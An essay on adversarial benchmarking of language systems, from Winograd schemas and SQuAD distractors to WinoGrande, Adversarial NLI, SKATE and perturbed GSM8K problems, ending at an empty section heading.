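# Whether weak benchmarks of intelligence remain informative once adversarial generation can defeat them

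## What a weak benchmark is, and two ways to defeat one

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two and share an ambiguous pronoun, which refers to something different in each sentence. In the standard example, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big," "it" is the trophy. When "big" is replaced with "small", "it" is the suitcase. Grammar permits either reading of each sentence, but people choose the right one because they know that an object won't fit in a container if the object is too large or the container is too small. The schemas are named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, whose 1972 doctoral thesis included a pair in which councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence or because "they" advocated it.

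In 2011 Hector Levesque, also a computer scientist, proposed a list of such schemas as a test of machine intelligence. He intended it as an alternative to the Turing test, which a machine passes if a human interrogator cannot tell its typed conversation from a person's. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern (2012) gave the reasons at more length in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*. A machine taking the Turing test has to deceive, for example by inventing an answer when asked how tall it is. Free conversation also leaves room for evasion (some users of ELIZA, a very simple program from 1966, believed that they were talking to a psychiatrist), and judges can disagree about the same transcript. A schema has one right answer out of two, so a computer can mark it.

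The twins block tricks. The examiner picks one sentence of each pair at random. Any cue that does not depend on the changed word, such as choosing the noun that came last, points to the same noun in both twins, so it is right exactly half the time. Levesque and his co-authors also excluded pairs that a program could settle from word statistics alone. A sentence in which a racecar zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast fails this check, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together in ordinary text. Replacing the racecar with a delivery truck fixes the problem. They called a schema that passes this check "Google-proof". They expected that any program with near-human accuracy on such a list would very probably be showing behaviour that we say requires thinking in people.

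By 2019 systems were scoring above 90% on the published schemas, but few people thought that machines had acquired common sense. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), two of whom helped design the test, concede that solving schemas is not a proxy for commonsense reasoning, let alone for intelligence. Some of the trouble lay in the items, since 37 of the 273 sentences in the usual version could be solved by word association. In one of them, a storm brings a tree down through the roof of a house, and the owner has to get "it" repaired. A system can pick the roof simply because text mentions repairs alongside roofs more often than alongside trees.

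The collection was also too small to cover common sense. Ernest Davis wrote most of it himself in the summer of 2010, at about three schemas an hour. A hundred schemas are enough to tell a person from a guesser. Vid Kocijan and colleagues calculate that if a system gets 50 of 100 right, one can reject the hypothesis that its true accuracy is 95% with a confidence of around 1 − 10^-36. But only one schema in the collection deals with how people reason about what others believe, and none touches on ethics. Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis by e-mail in February 2011 that very smart engineers would find "clever tricks" for this one narrow problem without making progress on understanding. Ed Hovy, another researcher, guessed that a smart graduate student could solve it, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system to do much better than chance. The designers had themselves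 raised the same objection to the captcha, the distorted number that a website visitor must read. They rejected it as a test because a program might learn to read such numbers as well as people do and the task would still be "too limited to draw a general conclusion".

A list of schemas is a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems or estimate an ability. A benchmark is weak if a system could pass it without having the ability that its designers wanted it to show. A weak benchmark can still be hard. *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, the organisers' web page by Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, reports that in the only public contest, held in 2016, the best entrant got 58% on a first round of similar pronoun questions and nobody won a prize. The weakness usually comes from a shortcut, a regularity in the items that yields right answers without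 the intended ability, such as the link between roofs and repairs. A failure case is an item within the intended task that a system gets wrong and a competent person would get right.

Researchers also use benchmark results in two ways. They treat the absolute score, the share of items a system gets right, as a measure of its ability, and they compare scores to rank systems. A shortcut that raises every system's score by ten points makes the absolute scores misleading but doesn't change the ranking. If only some systems have learned the shortcut, the ranking becomes unreliable too.

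### Averages and worst cases

A score is an average over items, and the items come from somewhere. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, wrote this out for SQuAD, a benchmark in which a system answers questions about a paragraph from Wikipedia by picking out a stretch of its text. If v(x) is the mark that a system earns on item x, then its accuracy over n items is

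Acc = [v(x₁) + v(x₂) + … + v(xₙ)] / n

This is a fair estimate of how the system would do on more items from the same source, such as more questions like those people wrote about Wikipedia, or more schemas like those Davis thought of. It doesn't show how the system would do on items from other sources.

An adversary draws differently. He takes an item x and turns it into a new item A(x), often after watching how the system responds, with the aim of making it fail. The adversarial accuracy is

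Adv = [v(A(x₁)) + v(A(x₂)) + … + v(A(xₙ))] / n

and it means something only if a person would still judge the official answer to be correct. The adversary that Jia and Liang used most added to each paragraph a sentence that resembled the question without answering it. Across sixteen published systems the mean mark (F1, which gives part credit for a partly right answer) fell from 75.4 to 36.4. Both numbers are accurate. A system that looks for words in common with the question will do well on average as long as those words usually sit near the answer, and it will do badly once somebody plants them elsewhere.

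Searching for the worst item by itself lowers scores, though, even for a test-taker who fully understands the material. The adversary had up to five distracting sentences for each paragraph and kept the one that lowered the score most. When Jia and Liang scored people the same way, by their worst result across the versions, human F1 fell from 92.6 to 79.5. With one distracting sentence chosen at random, it was 89.2. They argue that most of the larger drop came from ordinary slips, which become more likely when people have more chances to make them.

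The same arithmetic applies to any imperfect system. If a system gets 99% of a task's items right, an adversary who draws items at random and checks the answers needs about a hundred tries on average to find a failure. If he can write unlimited items, he can collect unlimited failures. An endless supply of failures is therefore compatible with a very high average score, and does not by itself show whether the system fails on one item in a thousand or one in three.

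### Two ways to defeat a benchmark

Inferring intelligence from a benchmark score requires generalising from the items to the task, and then inferring the ability from success at the task. People trying to defeat a benchmark can attack either step.

The attack on generalisation produces items that a high-scoring system fails, which shows that the score overstated how well the system generalises. Sun and Emami (2024) did this in *EvoGrad* with Winograd schemas, after language models had come close to human scores on several versions of the test. They began with fourteen sentences that every model in their study resolved correctly and had people alter them a word at a time. In one original, somebody pours water from a bottle into a cup until "it" is full. A few changes later, "full" has become "empty", so "it" refers to the bottle instead of the cup. They used ChatGPT and a dictionary of synonyms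 to expand the set to 3,691 sentences. The best model tested, GPT-3.5, got 65.0% right on the largest set of test sentences, where guessing would get about half right. Three human annotators averaged 92.8%.

Part of this wide gap comes from how the fourteen originals were chosen. All the models had answered them correctly, so the starting score was 100% by selection, and on a two-way question some of those correct answers will have been luck. But new sentences did not have to fool a model to be included. The 65% is therefore an average over near neighbours of familiar sentences, which makes it more damaging than a worst case would be. It does not show whether GPT-3.5 had no common sense or had some and applied it unreliably.

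The attack on the inference to ability needs no new failures. It aims to show that a system can obtain the score, or a good part of it, without the ability. *Back to Square One* (Elazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested RoBERTa, a language model that scored 89.7% on the Winograd sentences after training on a large collection of similar ones. The paper removed the information needed to answer and tested the model again. One version deleted both candidate nouns. Another kept only the part with the pronoun, so the model had to match "because it is too large" to a trophy or a suitcase without any other context. A person could only guess at the answers, but RoBERTa scored 60.7% on the first version and 64.9% on the second.

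If the mutilated text gave away the answer in a share s of the items, and the model was right half the time on the rest, then s + (1 − s)/2 = 0.649. On that rough assumption, about three items in ten leaked their answers (s ≈ 0.3). That establishes that shortcuts existed but falls well short of explaining the whole 89.7%, although the full sentences may contain further shortcuts that the cutting destroyed. When Elazar and colleagues gave a point only if the model got both twins right, the score fell to 79.4%. The drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because a system that erred at random on one sentence in ten would get both twins right only about eight times in ten.

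Each attack can succeed without the other. A model that had memorised the answers to the published schemas would have the score without the ability, even if nobody had yet tested it on a new one. (Some of the schemas were in the training text of GPT-3, an earlier model from OpenAI.) A person who understands the sentences will still get a few wrong if somebody searches long enough for ones that cause mistakes. In practice the two attacks often go together, because anyone who has found a shortcut knows how to make it fail, for example by writing a story in which the tree gets the repairs. The attack on generalisation is a reason to trust the score over a smaller range of items, whereas the attack on the inference to ability is a reason to doubt what even the right answers meant. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist whom Ananya quotes in *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed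 by current tests*, makes the second objection when she says that beating people on a benchmark named after a general ability is different from beating them at the ability.

### The dispute

People disagree about what to do with a test after either kind of defeat. Some would abandon it as a measure of intelligence. Yanai Elazar told Ananya that a good result on a dataset shows good performance on that dataset and nothing more, and Kocijan and his co-authors doubt that any collection of bite-sized instances of one simple task can test common sense adequately. Others hold that the score is still evidence, if imperfect. Both views appear in the comments under *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"*, a LessWrong post. Etzioni, an AI researcher, had put the trophy problem to Amazon's assistant Alexa, got no useful answer, and took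 this as a sign of how far off human-level AI was. One commenter replied that the language model GPT-2 had just raised the best score for a language model on such problems from 63% to 71%, with people at about 92%, and took this as a lesson in how fast things can move. Another thought schemas were more useful as a guide to writing questions that stump a machine than as a fixed test. A third proposal, close to this one, is to build tests out of the failures. Bowman and Dahl (2021) reject it in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*. They agree that unreliable systems score too well on the standard benchmarks, but argue that adversarial test sets guarantee poor results from current models and obscure the abilities the tests are meant to measure.

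Experiments can at least partly check the beliefs behind these positions. Anyone who would drop a benchmark because of its failure cases has to say whether a failure shows a missing ability or the kind of slip that people also make. Those who would keep it can concede a good deal about absolute scores if the ranking holds, so it matters whether better systems still score higher on a test full of shortcuts. A test made of failures is worth building only if the failures last. If the next system gets most of them right with no special effort, they were quirks of one model. All of these positions also depend on how high a system can score without the ability being tested. If shortcuts can't take a system past 65%, a score of 90% requires something besides shortcuts.

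## How failure cases are generated

It is fairly easy to collect wrong answers from a system but harder to confirm that they are wrong, and the methods in use confirm this in very different ways.

Adversarial tests differ from ordinary tests in where their items come from. Potts (2020) explains in the lecture slides *Adversarial testing* that a standard evaluation draws its training and test items from a single process, while an adversarial one adds test items that somebody suspects or knows will be hard for the system. A theory of the system's weaknesses is enough to suspect that an item will be hard, but knowing requires running the system on it.

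### Altering existing items

The simplest method changes an item with a known answer in a way that has a predictable effect on that answer. Several of Potts's examples come from natural language inference, a task in which a system reads a passage and a statement and decides whether the statement follows from the passage, contradicts it or does neither. For example, if the passage says that a couple are sitting outside a restaurant enjoying wine, the statement "a couple are drinking wine" follows. In 2018, Max Glockner and colleagues swapped single words in such items. If "wine" in the statement becomes "champagne", the statement no longer follows, but the passage doesn't rule it out. The same year, Aakanksha Naik and colleagues added "and false is not true" to the end of statements, which doesn't change their meaning but may mislead a system that treats "not" as a sign of contradiction.

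The distracting sentences that Jia and Liang added to SQuAD paragraphs took more work, because each had to resemble an answer without being one. A program first changes the question's meaning by replacing nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. For example, "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?" The program then picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a prepared list, in this case "Central Park." About fifty hand-written rules combine the altered question and the fake answer into the statement "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Five workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, each correct the grammar, and three others discard any version that is still ungrammatical or that conflicts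 with the real answer.

The surviving sentence goes at the end of the paragraph. For example, one paragraph about the Super Bowl comes with a question about which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. A leading system of the time correctly answered "John Elway". When the paragraph ended with a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean, who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", the same system answered "Jeff Dean".

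Jia and Liang made two test sets in this way. AddSent uses whichever approved sentence lowered the system's score the most, while AddOneSent uses one picked at random, without testing it on the system. ReasoNet, the best of their sixteen systems on the original questions, scored 81 F1 on those, 39 on AddSent and 50 on AddOneSent, so most of the drop didn't depend on searching for the worst sentence. One version of Mnemonic Reader scored slightly lower on the original questions, at 78.5, but had the best score of the sixteen on both AddSent (46.6) and AddOneSent (56.0). All sixteen systems date from 2017 or earlier.

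The systems usually failed for the reason Jia and Liang intended. In 96.6% of the failures of the four systems they studied most closely, the wrong answer came from the added sentence. Only 27.3% of people's wrong answers on the altered paragraphs came from it. Jia and Liang also read a hundred failures of one system and found only one in which the added sentence could pass for a real answer, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic".

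A variant called AddAny drops the requirement that the added text make sense. A program starts with ten random common words and replaces them one at a time, keeping whichever replacement most lowers the system's expected score. This can take thousands of queries per question. AddAny brought the average F1 of the four systems down to 6.7, but the strings of words worked mainly on the system for which the program had found them. Those that reduced one system, BiDAF, to 4.8 left another at 58.4. The grammatical sentences transferred much better: those chosen to fool BiDAF left the other system at 32.7, not far above the 27.3 it scored on sentences chosen to fool it directly. A failure that exploits a widespread weakness, such as matching words in the question, is therefore better evidence about a whole class of systems than a failure caused by gibberish.

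When Jia and Liang trained BiDAF on paragraphs with a distracting sentence added at the end, its AddSent score rose from 34.8 to 70.4. They then moved the distracting sentence to the start of the paragraph and used a different list of fake answers. The retrained system scored 39.2, compared with 34.3 for the original system. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the specific fake answers used in training, such as "Jeff Dean".

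### Filtering a large pool

Another method starts with a large pool of items and discards those that are too easy to predict, instead of writing new items to fool a system. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) used it to build *WinoGrande*, a set of questions modelled on Winograd schemas but much larger than the original set. Workers on Mechanical Turk wrote about 38,000 pairs of twin sentences. To avoid repetition, they had to include a word from a randomly assigned how-to article. Three other workers checked each sentence. About 53,000 sentences passed, meaning that most of the checkers picked the intended answer, found it clearly better than the alternative and could not get it from word association alone.

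The filtering algorithm, AFLite, takes a numerical representation of each sentence as input. To produce these, Sakaguchi and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 5,000 of the sentences, used another 1,000 to check the training, and then discarded all 6,000. For each remaining sentence, they recorded the embedding, which is the list of numbers the model uses internally to represent the sentence.

It draws 10,000 sentences at random and trains a linear classifier on them, a simple statistical model that predicts the answer from a weighted sum of the numbers. The classifier then predicts the answers to all the sentences that it did not train on. The algorithm does this 64 times with different random draws, so that in the first pass each sentence receives about fifty predictions from classifiers that have never seen it. Its score is

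score = correct predictions for the sentence / all predictions for the sentence

The algorithm removes the 500 highest-scoring sentences, provided that each scores at least 0.75, and repeats the process on the rest. It stops when fewer than 500 sentences reach the threshold. For WinoGrande this took more than sixty passes and left 12,282 sentences, just over a quarter of the pool.

AFLite's repeated filtering matters because each removal changes what a classifier can learn from the remaining items. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras et al., 2020) describes the ideal as the subset, of at least a given size, on which the best classifier does worst. Nobody can search all the subsets of a large pool, so AFLite removes the most predictable items in batches. On SNLI, a natural language inference benchmark, RoBERTa scored 62.6% after the repeated filtering and 72.1% after a single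 pass with one model that removed the same number of items.

AFLite removed a sentence from WinoGrande about a monkey who loves playing with balls but ignores blocks because he finds "them" exciting. Its twin replaces "exciting" with "dull". No single word reveals the answer, but the pleasant adjective goes with the thing the monkey likes and the unpleasant one with the thing he ignores. A classifier trained on many sentences of this shape can match the two without using any facts about monkeys or toys. One sentence that remained says that Robert wakes at nine and Samuel at six, so "he" has less time to get ready for school.

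The monkey sentence is a convincing example of a shortcut, but the filter can also remove sound questions. Its simple classifiers use embeddings from RoBERTa, which had been trained on 5,000 similar questions. If RoBERTa had reached an answer by sound reasoning, its embedding might make that answer just as easy to predict. AFLite can't distinguish the two cases, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that it may remove genuinely easy items. On SNLI, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6% when they trained and tested it on the filtered data. It scored 88.3% with a random sample of the same size, so having less training data explains little of the drop. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, which suggests that the filter had partly selected for difficult questions or doubtful labels.

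Filtering also weakened one of the original test's defences, because AFLite often removes one twin and keeps the other. Sakaguchi and colleagues report that about a third of the remaining questions have no twin, while Kocijan and colleagues put the share at slightly more than half. On these questions, a cue that ignores the changed word is no longer guaranteed to be right exactly half the time. Kocijan and colleagues add that many of the remaining sentences do not meet the criteria for a Winograd schema.

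Filtering makes failures more common in a test set, but it doesn't guarantee that a system will fail any particular item. The best model in the 2019 paper still got 79.1% of the surviving items right, compared with 94% for people, and *WinoWhat* (2025) cites a score of 87.5% for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

### People writing against a live model

Researchers can collect failures directly by paying people to find them. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) did this for natural language inference. A writer on Mechanical Turk sees a short passage and a target label: "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" or neither. He has to write a statement that fits the label but that the adversary model, the model he is trying to fool, will classify wrongly. After each attempt he sees the probability the model gave each label, so he can tell whether he is getting closer.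 If the model answers correctly, he tries again, up to five times in the first round and up to ten in later ones. If it answers wrongly, he explains why he thinks it did.

One passage describes a goose that ran onto a rugby pitch and left as the crowd chanted its name. The writer's statement was that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This follows from the passage, since people can't very well chant a name without thinking they know it, but the model classified the statement as neither correct nor incorrect.

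A writer could fool the model most easily by giving a wrong label. To prevent this, Nie and colleagues paid a bonus only when the model was wrong and other people confirmed the writer's label. Two checkers looked at each apparent failure. If they disagreed, a third decided, and if the three couldn't settle on a label, the item was discarded. Checkers who agreed with each other could also overrule the writer, but such an item could enter only the training data. The test sets contain only confirmed failures, some of them by writers who contributed nothing to the training data, so that a model can't gain from having learned a particular writer's habits.

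The collection ran in three rounds, each against a stronger model. The first round used BERT, a language model from 2018. For the second, Nie and colleagues trained several copies of RoBERTa on older data and the first round's items, and a program picked one copy at random for each turn so that writers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single model. The third round used RoBERTa again, trained on the second round's items as well, and added news, fiction, court transcripts and instructions to the Wikipedia passages of the earlier rounds. Confirmed failures made up 18.3% of the statements people wrote in the first round, 8.1% in the second and 8.6% in the third. The third-round share was only 6.9% on Wikipedia passages, so some of the model's improvement was specific to the kind of text used in the earlier rounds.

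Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) set up a similar contest for reading comprehension in *Beat the AI*, which produced the AdversarialQA dataset. The writer reads a Wikipedia passage, types a question and highlights the answer. The interface displays a warning that the AI is "quite smart" and advice not to reuse words from the passage. The model then answers the question, and a program measures the word overlap between the two answers as an F1 score. If the score is above 40%, the model wins and the writer has to try another question. The threshold is low so that "New York City" still counts as a match when the writer highlighted "New York".

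Bartolo and colleagues ran the procedure three times, against BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, and kept 12,000 questions each time. They paid writers two dollars for a task of up to five successful questions. Writers beat BiDAF on 59.4% of their attempts, BERT on 47.1% and RoBERTa on 44.0%. Three other people then tried to answer each question meant for use as a test item, and the question stayed in if at least one of them gave the writer's answer. Even with this lenient check, 12% of the questions written against BiDAF and 17% of those written against RoBERTa failed.

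The web platform Dynabench turned these one-off collections into an ongoing process. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) introduced the platform with four tasks: natural language inference, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. Writers can see the model's probabilities and which words most influenced its prediction, and other people check the items that fool it. When the model has improved enough, the organisers put the new version on the site and open another round. For a fourth round of natural language inference, they used two models with different designs so that the items would depend less on the weaknesses of either.

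The procedure varied across the four tasks. For hate speech, where the right label can depend on who is speaking and to whom, Kiela and colleagues hired and trained analysts instead of using casual workers. For sentiment, they compared workers who wrote sentences from scratch with workers who edited a sentence from a real product or service review until it fooled the model. The editors made substantial changes, and their sentences were more varied than those written from scratch.

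### Models writing for one another

Models can write test questions faster than people can, but if a model also supplies the answers, its mistakes end up in the answer key. *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, 2025) avoids this by using only questions whose answers a computer can determine. Each question is a short program, and the task is to predict its output. The system finds the right answer by running the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no harm. Many other puzzles can be written this way. One of the paper's examples, counting the r's in "strawberry", becomes a program that counts the letter and prints the total.

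In each of fifty rounds, every model sets one question, and all the models, including the one that set it, try to answer. A question counts only if the code runs without error, the setter supplies nine different wrong answers, and the question differs enough from the setter's earlier ones, which a program checks by comparing embeddings. A model gets three attempts to write a valid question and is told why any attempt failed. Each model answering a question sees the right answer and three of the nine wrong ones in random order. It answers repeatedly, with the options reshuffled, until the program has a stable estimate of how often the model is right. This keeps a lucky guess or a preference for one position, such as option B, from deciding the result.

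The best question for a setter is one that it can answer and its rivals can't. Under the instructions, a model earns a point for each valid question it sets and each correct answer it gives. It earns nothing directly from its rivals' mistakes, which matter only if it is trying to finish ahead of them. Even so, two of the six models in the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, set questions that became harder for the others as the game went on. On one question, Gemini 2.0 Flash was always right and Sonnet 3.5 always wrong, although Sonnet 3.5 ranked higher overall. Claude Haiku 3.5 set no questions that it could reliably answer itself. This didn't affect the answer key, because a setter doesn't need to know what its own program prints.

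Gould and colleagues note that a model that can run code will solve every question immediately, and that models that share a blind spot may never write questions about it. Counting the mistakes as failure cases is also difficult because no person takes part in SKATE, so there is no evidence that a competent person would have predicted the output correctly. The sandbox guarantees that the official answer is right, but tracing a long program by hand is tedious and error-prone, so it may not be reasonable to expect anyone to find that answer.

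### What a failure costs, and who vouches for the answer

AdversarialQA cost about $27,000, including worker training and checks. Each of its 36,000 questions had beaten the model it was written to fool, so the cost per failure was 75 cents, or nearly 90 cents excluding the questions that other readers could not answer. Nie and colleagues report time instead of money. Their writers needed a little under five minutes on average for each confirmed failure, not counting the checkers' time.

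Somebody has to write the pool of sentences before it can be filtered. WinoGrande paid workers 40 cents for each pair of twin sentences and 3 cents for each sentence they checked. At those rates, with three checks per sentence, the writing and checking cost about $22,000, or some $1.80 for each sentence kept after filtering. The best model of the time got only about a fifth of these wrong, so each actual failure cost nearly nine dollars. That figure overstates the cost a little, because the discarded sentences were used as training data. For SKATE, the cost is that of computing the models' answers. Adding "and false is not true" to existing items costs almost nothing.

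The failures that take the least effort to generate tend to be the strangest. People rarely end a sentence with "and false is not true", or mention the NBC division of Central Park when writing about television. A system could mishandle such text and still cope with everything its users are likely to send it. A person might say something like the statement about the goose, but such statements were also written to make a machine fail. Filtered items can be the most natural, since their writers weren't trying to defeat a model.

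The reliability of an item's official answer depends on where the answer came from. An altered item keeps the original answer on the assumption that the change had the intended effect. Jia and Liang read a hundred altered items, and the assumption held in all but one. AFLite also keeps existing labels, but it selects items that classifiers predict poorly. This tends to retain wrong labels, which are hard to predict, and AFLite doesn't recheck labels after the selection. When people write the items, the answer depends on agreement among a few readers. An expert who reviewed 1,500 Adversarial NLI items marked only 3 to 4% as ambiguous or debatable.

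Agreement between checkers doesn't guarantee that a label is sound. In one item, a man answering a survey gives all the information he feels comfortable sharing, and the statement is that he gave some of it. The official label is "definitely incorrect", and both checkers agreed. A logician would object that a man who gave all of it also gave some. In another item, the statement is that *Toolbox Murders* is both 41 and 15 years old. This is true in 2019, because there are two films of that name, from 1978 and 2004. A system that uses today's date will be marked wrong for a correct answer.

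### Why the supply does not run out

Nie and colleagues are not worried that models will master their test, since they "will always be able to collect a new round". They can do so because a system that gets a share ε of a task's N possible items wrong has ε × N failures, and for language N is enormous. A passage with twenty places where a writer can choose among ten suitable words has 10^20 versions. A system that gets one in a million of them wrong fails on 10^14, which would take about three million years to write down at one a second. If the system were a thousand times more reliable, writing down its failures on this single passage would still take three thousand years.

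The argument applies only when the space of items is large and the system makes at least some errors in it. Noughts and crosses has only a few thousand positions, so one could list and correct every mistake a program makes. Errors also come in families, and a whole family can disappear at once, so a system might get every version of a particular passage right. Retraining largely removed one family from BiDAF, the errors caused by distracting last sentences with familiar fake answers, but a small change to the position and names exposed another. For the same reason, most of the 10^14 failures would be near copies of one another, so counting them reveals little about how many different weaknesses a system has.

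Failure cases can still become harder to find. Writers for Adversarial NLI averaged 3.4 attempts per passage in the first round and 6.4 in the second, and verified failures also took them longer. Checking candidates may become a greater constraint than finding them, because an item that people also get wrong is not a failure case. In Bartolo and colleagues' study, the questions that beat stronger models were also harder for people. Human F1 fell from 78.5 on questions written against BiDAF to 73.7 on those written against RoBERTa, even after the questions that nobody could answer were removed.

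## The case for abandoning a benchmark that can be defeated

A system can score very high on a benchmark even if its failures can be generated endlessly, so a list of mistakes isn't enough to justify abandoning the benchmark. Critics have offered several arguments for doing so. Some say that the failures disprove the general claim the score was meant to support, or that a shortcut explains the system's right answers as well as its wrong ones. Others point out that whole kinds of failure survive after developers have fixed the known examples. A further objection, which doesn't depend on failure cases, is that a score stops measuring the ability once developers aim at the test.

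### What a failed variant refutes

A child who knows how to work out how many kiwis Oliver picked can also work out how many plums Sophie picked. Anyone who understands a kind of problem can solve plain variants of it. A system that fails the variants therefore doesn't understand the problems, however many of the originals it solved.

A failure on one variant of a question shows that a system lacks understanding only if understanding implies success on every plain variant, and people do not meet that standard. In Jia and Liang's experiment, human scores also fell when only the worst answers counted. If understanding instead implies getting nearly all the variants right, a few failures do not show that the system lacks it. Finding out how often the system fails requires writing a representative set of variants and counting the right answers, which produces another benchmark score.

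The case for abandoning a benchmark that can be defeated does hold against a claim of near-perfect reliability, which some jobs require. Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, argue that average scores hide how much a system's answers vary and how bad the worst ones are. They went back to a 2016 competition in which teams of statisticians each wrote a script to estimate a treatment's effect in 7,700 artificial datasets they couldn't see. Given the same instructions, OpenAI's ChatGPT Codex 5.2 produced twenty scripts. Three didn't run. Eight did about as well as the middle-ranking human entries, but five made extreme errors. Two of those five had a typical error of more than 100 billion standard deviations of the outcome. Statisticians would call an effect of 0.8 standard deviations large.

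The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, since all its scripts counted, while each team presumably entered its best. Even so, a good average doesn't justify letting such a system analyse data unsupervised. But Perrett and colleagues found the problem by building a test with a better scoring rule, which is a reason to repair benchmarks rather than abandon them.

### Word problems with the details changed

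Much of the evidence for these arguments comes from altered versions of school maths problems. GSM8K is a benchmark of school maths problems that need only basic arithmetic. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of these problems into templates by replacing names and numbers with variables. They added conditions to keep each problem sensible, such as requiring a division to give a whole number. A program then filled in each template fifty times to produce 5,000 new problems. The researchers read ten problems from each template and rechecked any of the 5,000 that fewer than two models had solved. They tested 25 models, showing each one eight worked examples before every question.

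Another version adds a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190. Both Meta's Llama3-8B and OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering), subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

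These are some of the scores that Mirzadeh and colleagues report, in per cent:

| Model | Original 100 problems | Names and numbers changed | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

New names alone made little difference, and new numbers lowered scores more. Even both changes together lowered the best models' scores by at most a few points. The irrelevant clause lowered scores far more. With it, o1-preview scored 15 points lower than on the problems that had only new names and numbers, and Phi-3-mini scored more than 60 points lower.

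Mirzadeh and colleagues also make much of how the scores varied. Across the fifty sets of 100 problems, the best and worst results of Google's Gemma2-9b were more than 12 points apart. Scores varied even when only the names changed, which they say one wouldn't expect of a schoolchild who understood the maths. They didn't test any schoolchildren, and chance alone would produce a spread of this size. If a system gets each problem right with probability p, the standard deviation of its score over sets of 100 problems is

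SD = √(p(1 − p) / 100)

At Gemma2-9b's average of 79%, the expected spread is about 4 points, and the actual spread was 3. The spread therefore shows that the model makes mistakes, which its average already showed.

The drop in average scores after the names and numbers changed is also less certain than it looks, because each original score comes from only 100 problems. A score of 96% on 100 problems has a standard error of about two points, so o1-preview's drop of 3.3 points could easily be chance. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2025) makes a similar criticism of the statistics. Mirzadeh and colleagues reject these critics' assumptions, but concede in an appendix that their results are not significant under them.

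Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-ran twenty of the models with a method that allows for some problems being harder than others, and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, and for four of the eight models the drop was no longer significant after adjusting for this.

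Twelve non-significant results don't prove that there was no drop, since a test with 100 original problems can easily miss a difference of a few points. In the 2024 study, 21 of the 25 models scored towards the high end of their range on the originals. This is weaker evidence of a general effect than it looks, because all 25 answered the same 100 problems, and the originals may have had easier numbers. Długosz and colleagues did not re-test the irrelevant clauses, where most of the drops were far too large to be due to chance.

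Newer models are much harder to distract. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) tested four models, three of them from 2025, on the same 100 problems. A language model rewrote the problems in various ways, and automatic checks rejected about a fifth of the results, leaving 4,473 test items. Her stability score is the share of correct answers, with heavily altered items counting for more. When irrelevant sentences were added, OpenAI's o4-mini had a stability of 0.97, against an accuracy of 0.98 on the original problems. Google's gemini-2.5-flash had a stability of 0.95 and an original accuracy of 0.94. Rewording the problems lowered each of these two models' scores by less than three points.

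Her irrelevant sentences were probably less misleading than the clause about the small kiwis. Microsoft's phi4-mini, a small model, scored no lower when she added them, whereas small models in the 2024 study lost most of their marks. GPT-4o-mini, which was tested in both studies, fell by 21 points in hers and 41 in the earlier one. The newer models have clearly improved on GPT-4o-mini, but her results don't show how they would do on the 2024 clauses.

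Golsefid also found that the three models stronger at maths (o4-mini, gemini-2.5-flash and GPT-4o-mini) flagged impossible premises only 7 or 8% of the time and otherwise calculated an answer. The weakest at maths, phi4-mini, flagged them 47% of the time. The instructions were to give a final number in a fixed format, which may have made the models less likely to flag a problem. That can't be the whole explanation, because all four flagged missing information more than 90% of the time when they needed it to solve the problem.

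*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) reports that thirteen kinds of alteration to maths problems caused small losses for leading models of early 2026, averaging 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Many of the alterations disguise the text, for instance by reversing or enciphering it, so they test decoding as much as reasoning. Qwen3, which anyone can download, fell to zero on some of them, but all the models did fairly well with substitutions that left the text readable.

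This robustness may not extend beyond English. Researchers at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, made five versions of each problem in a multilingual relative of GSM8K and tested models in nine languages. In many of the languages with little text to train on, changing the digits still caused large drops in accuracy.

### Whether one cause explains the passes and the failures

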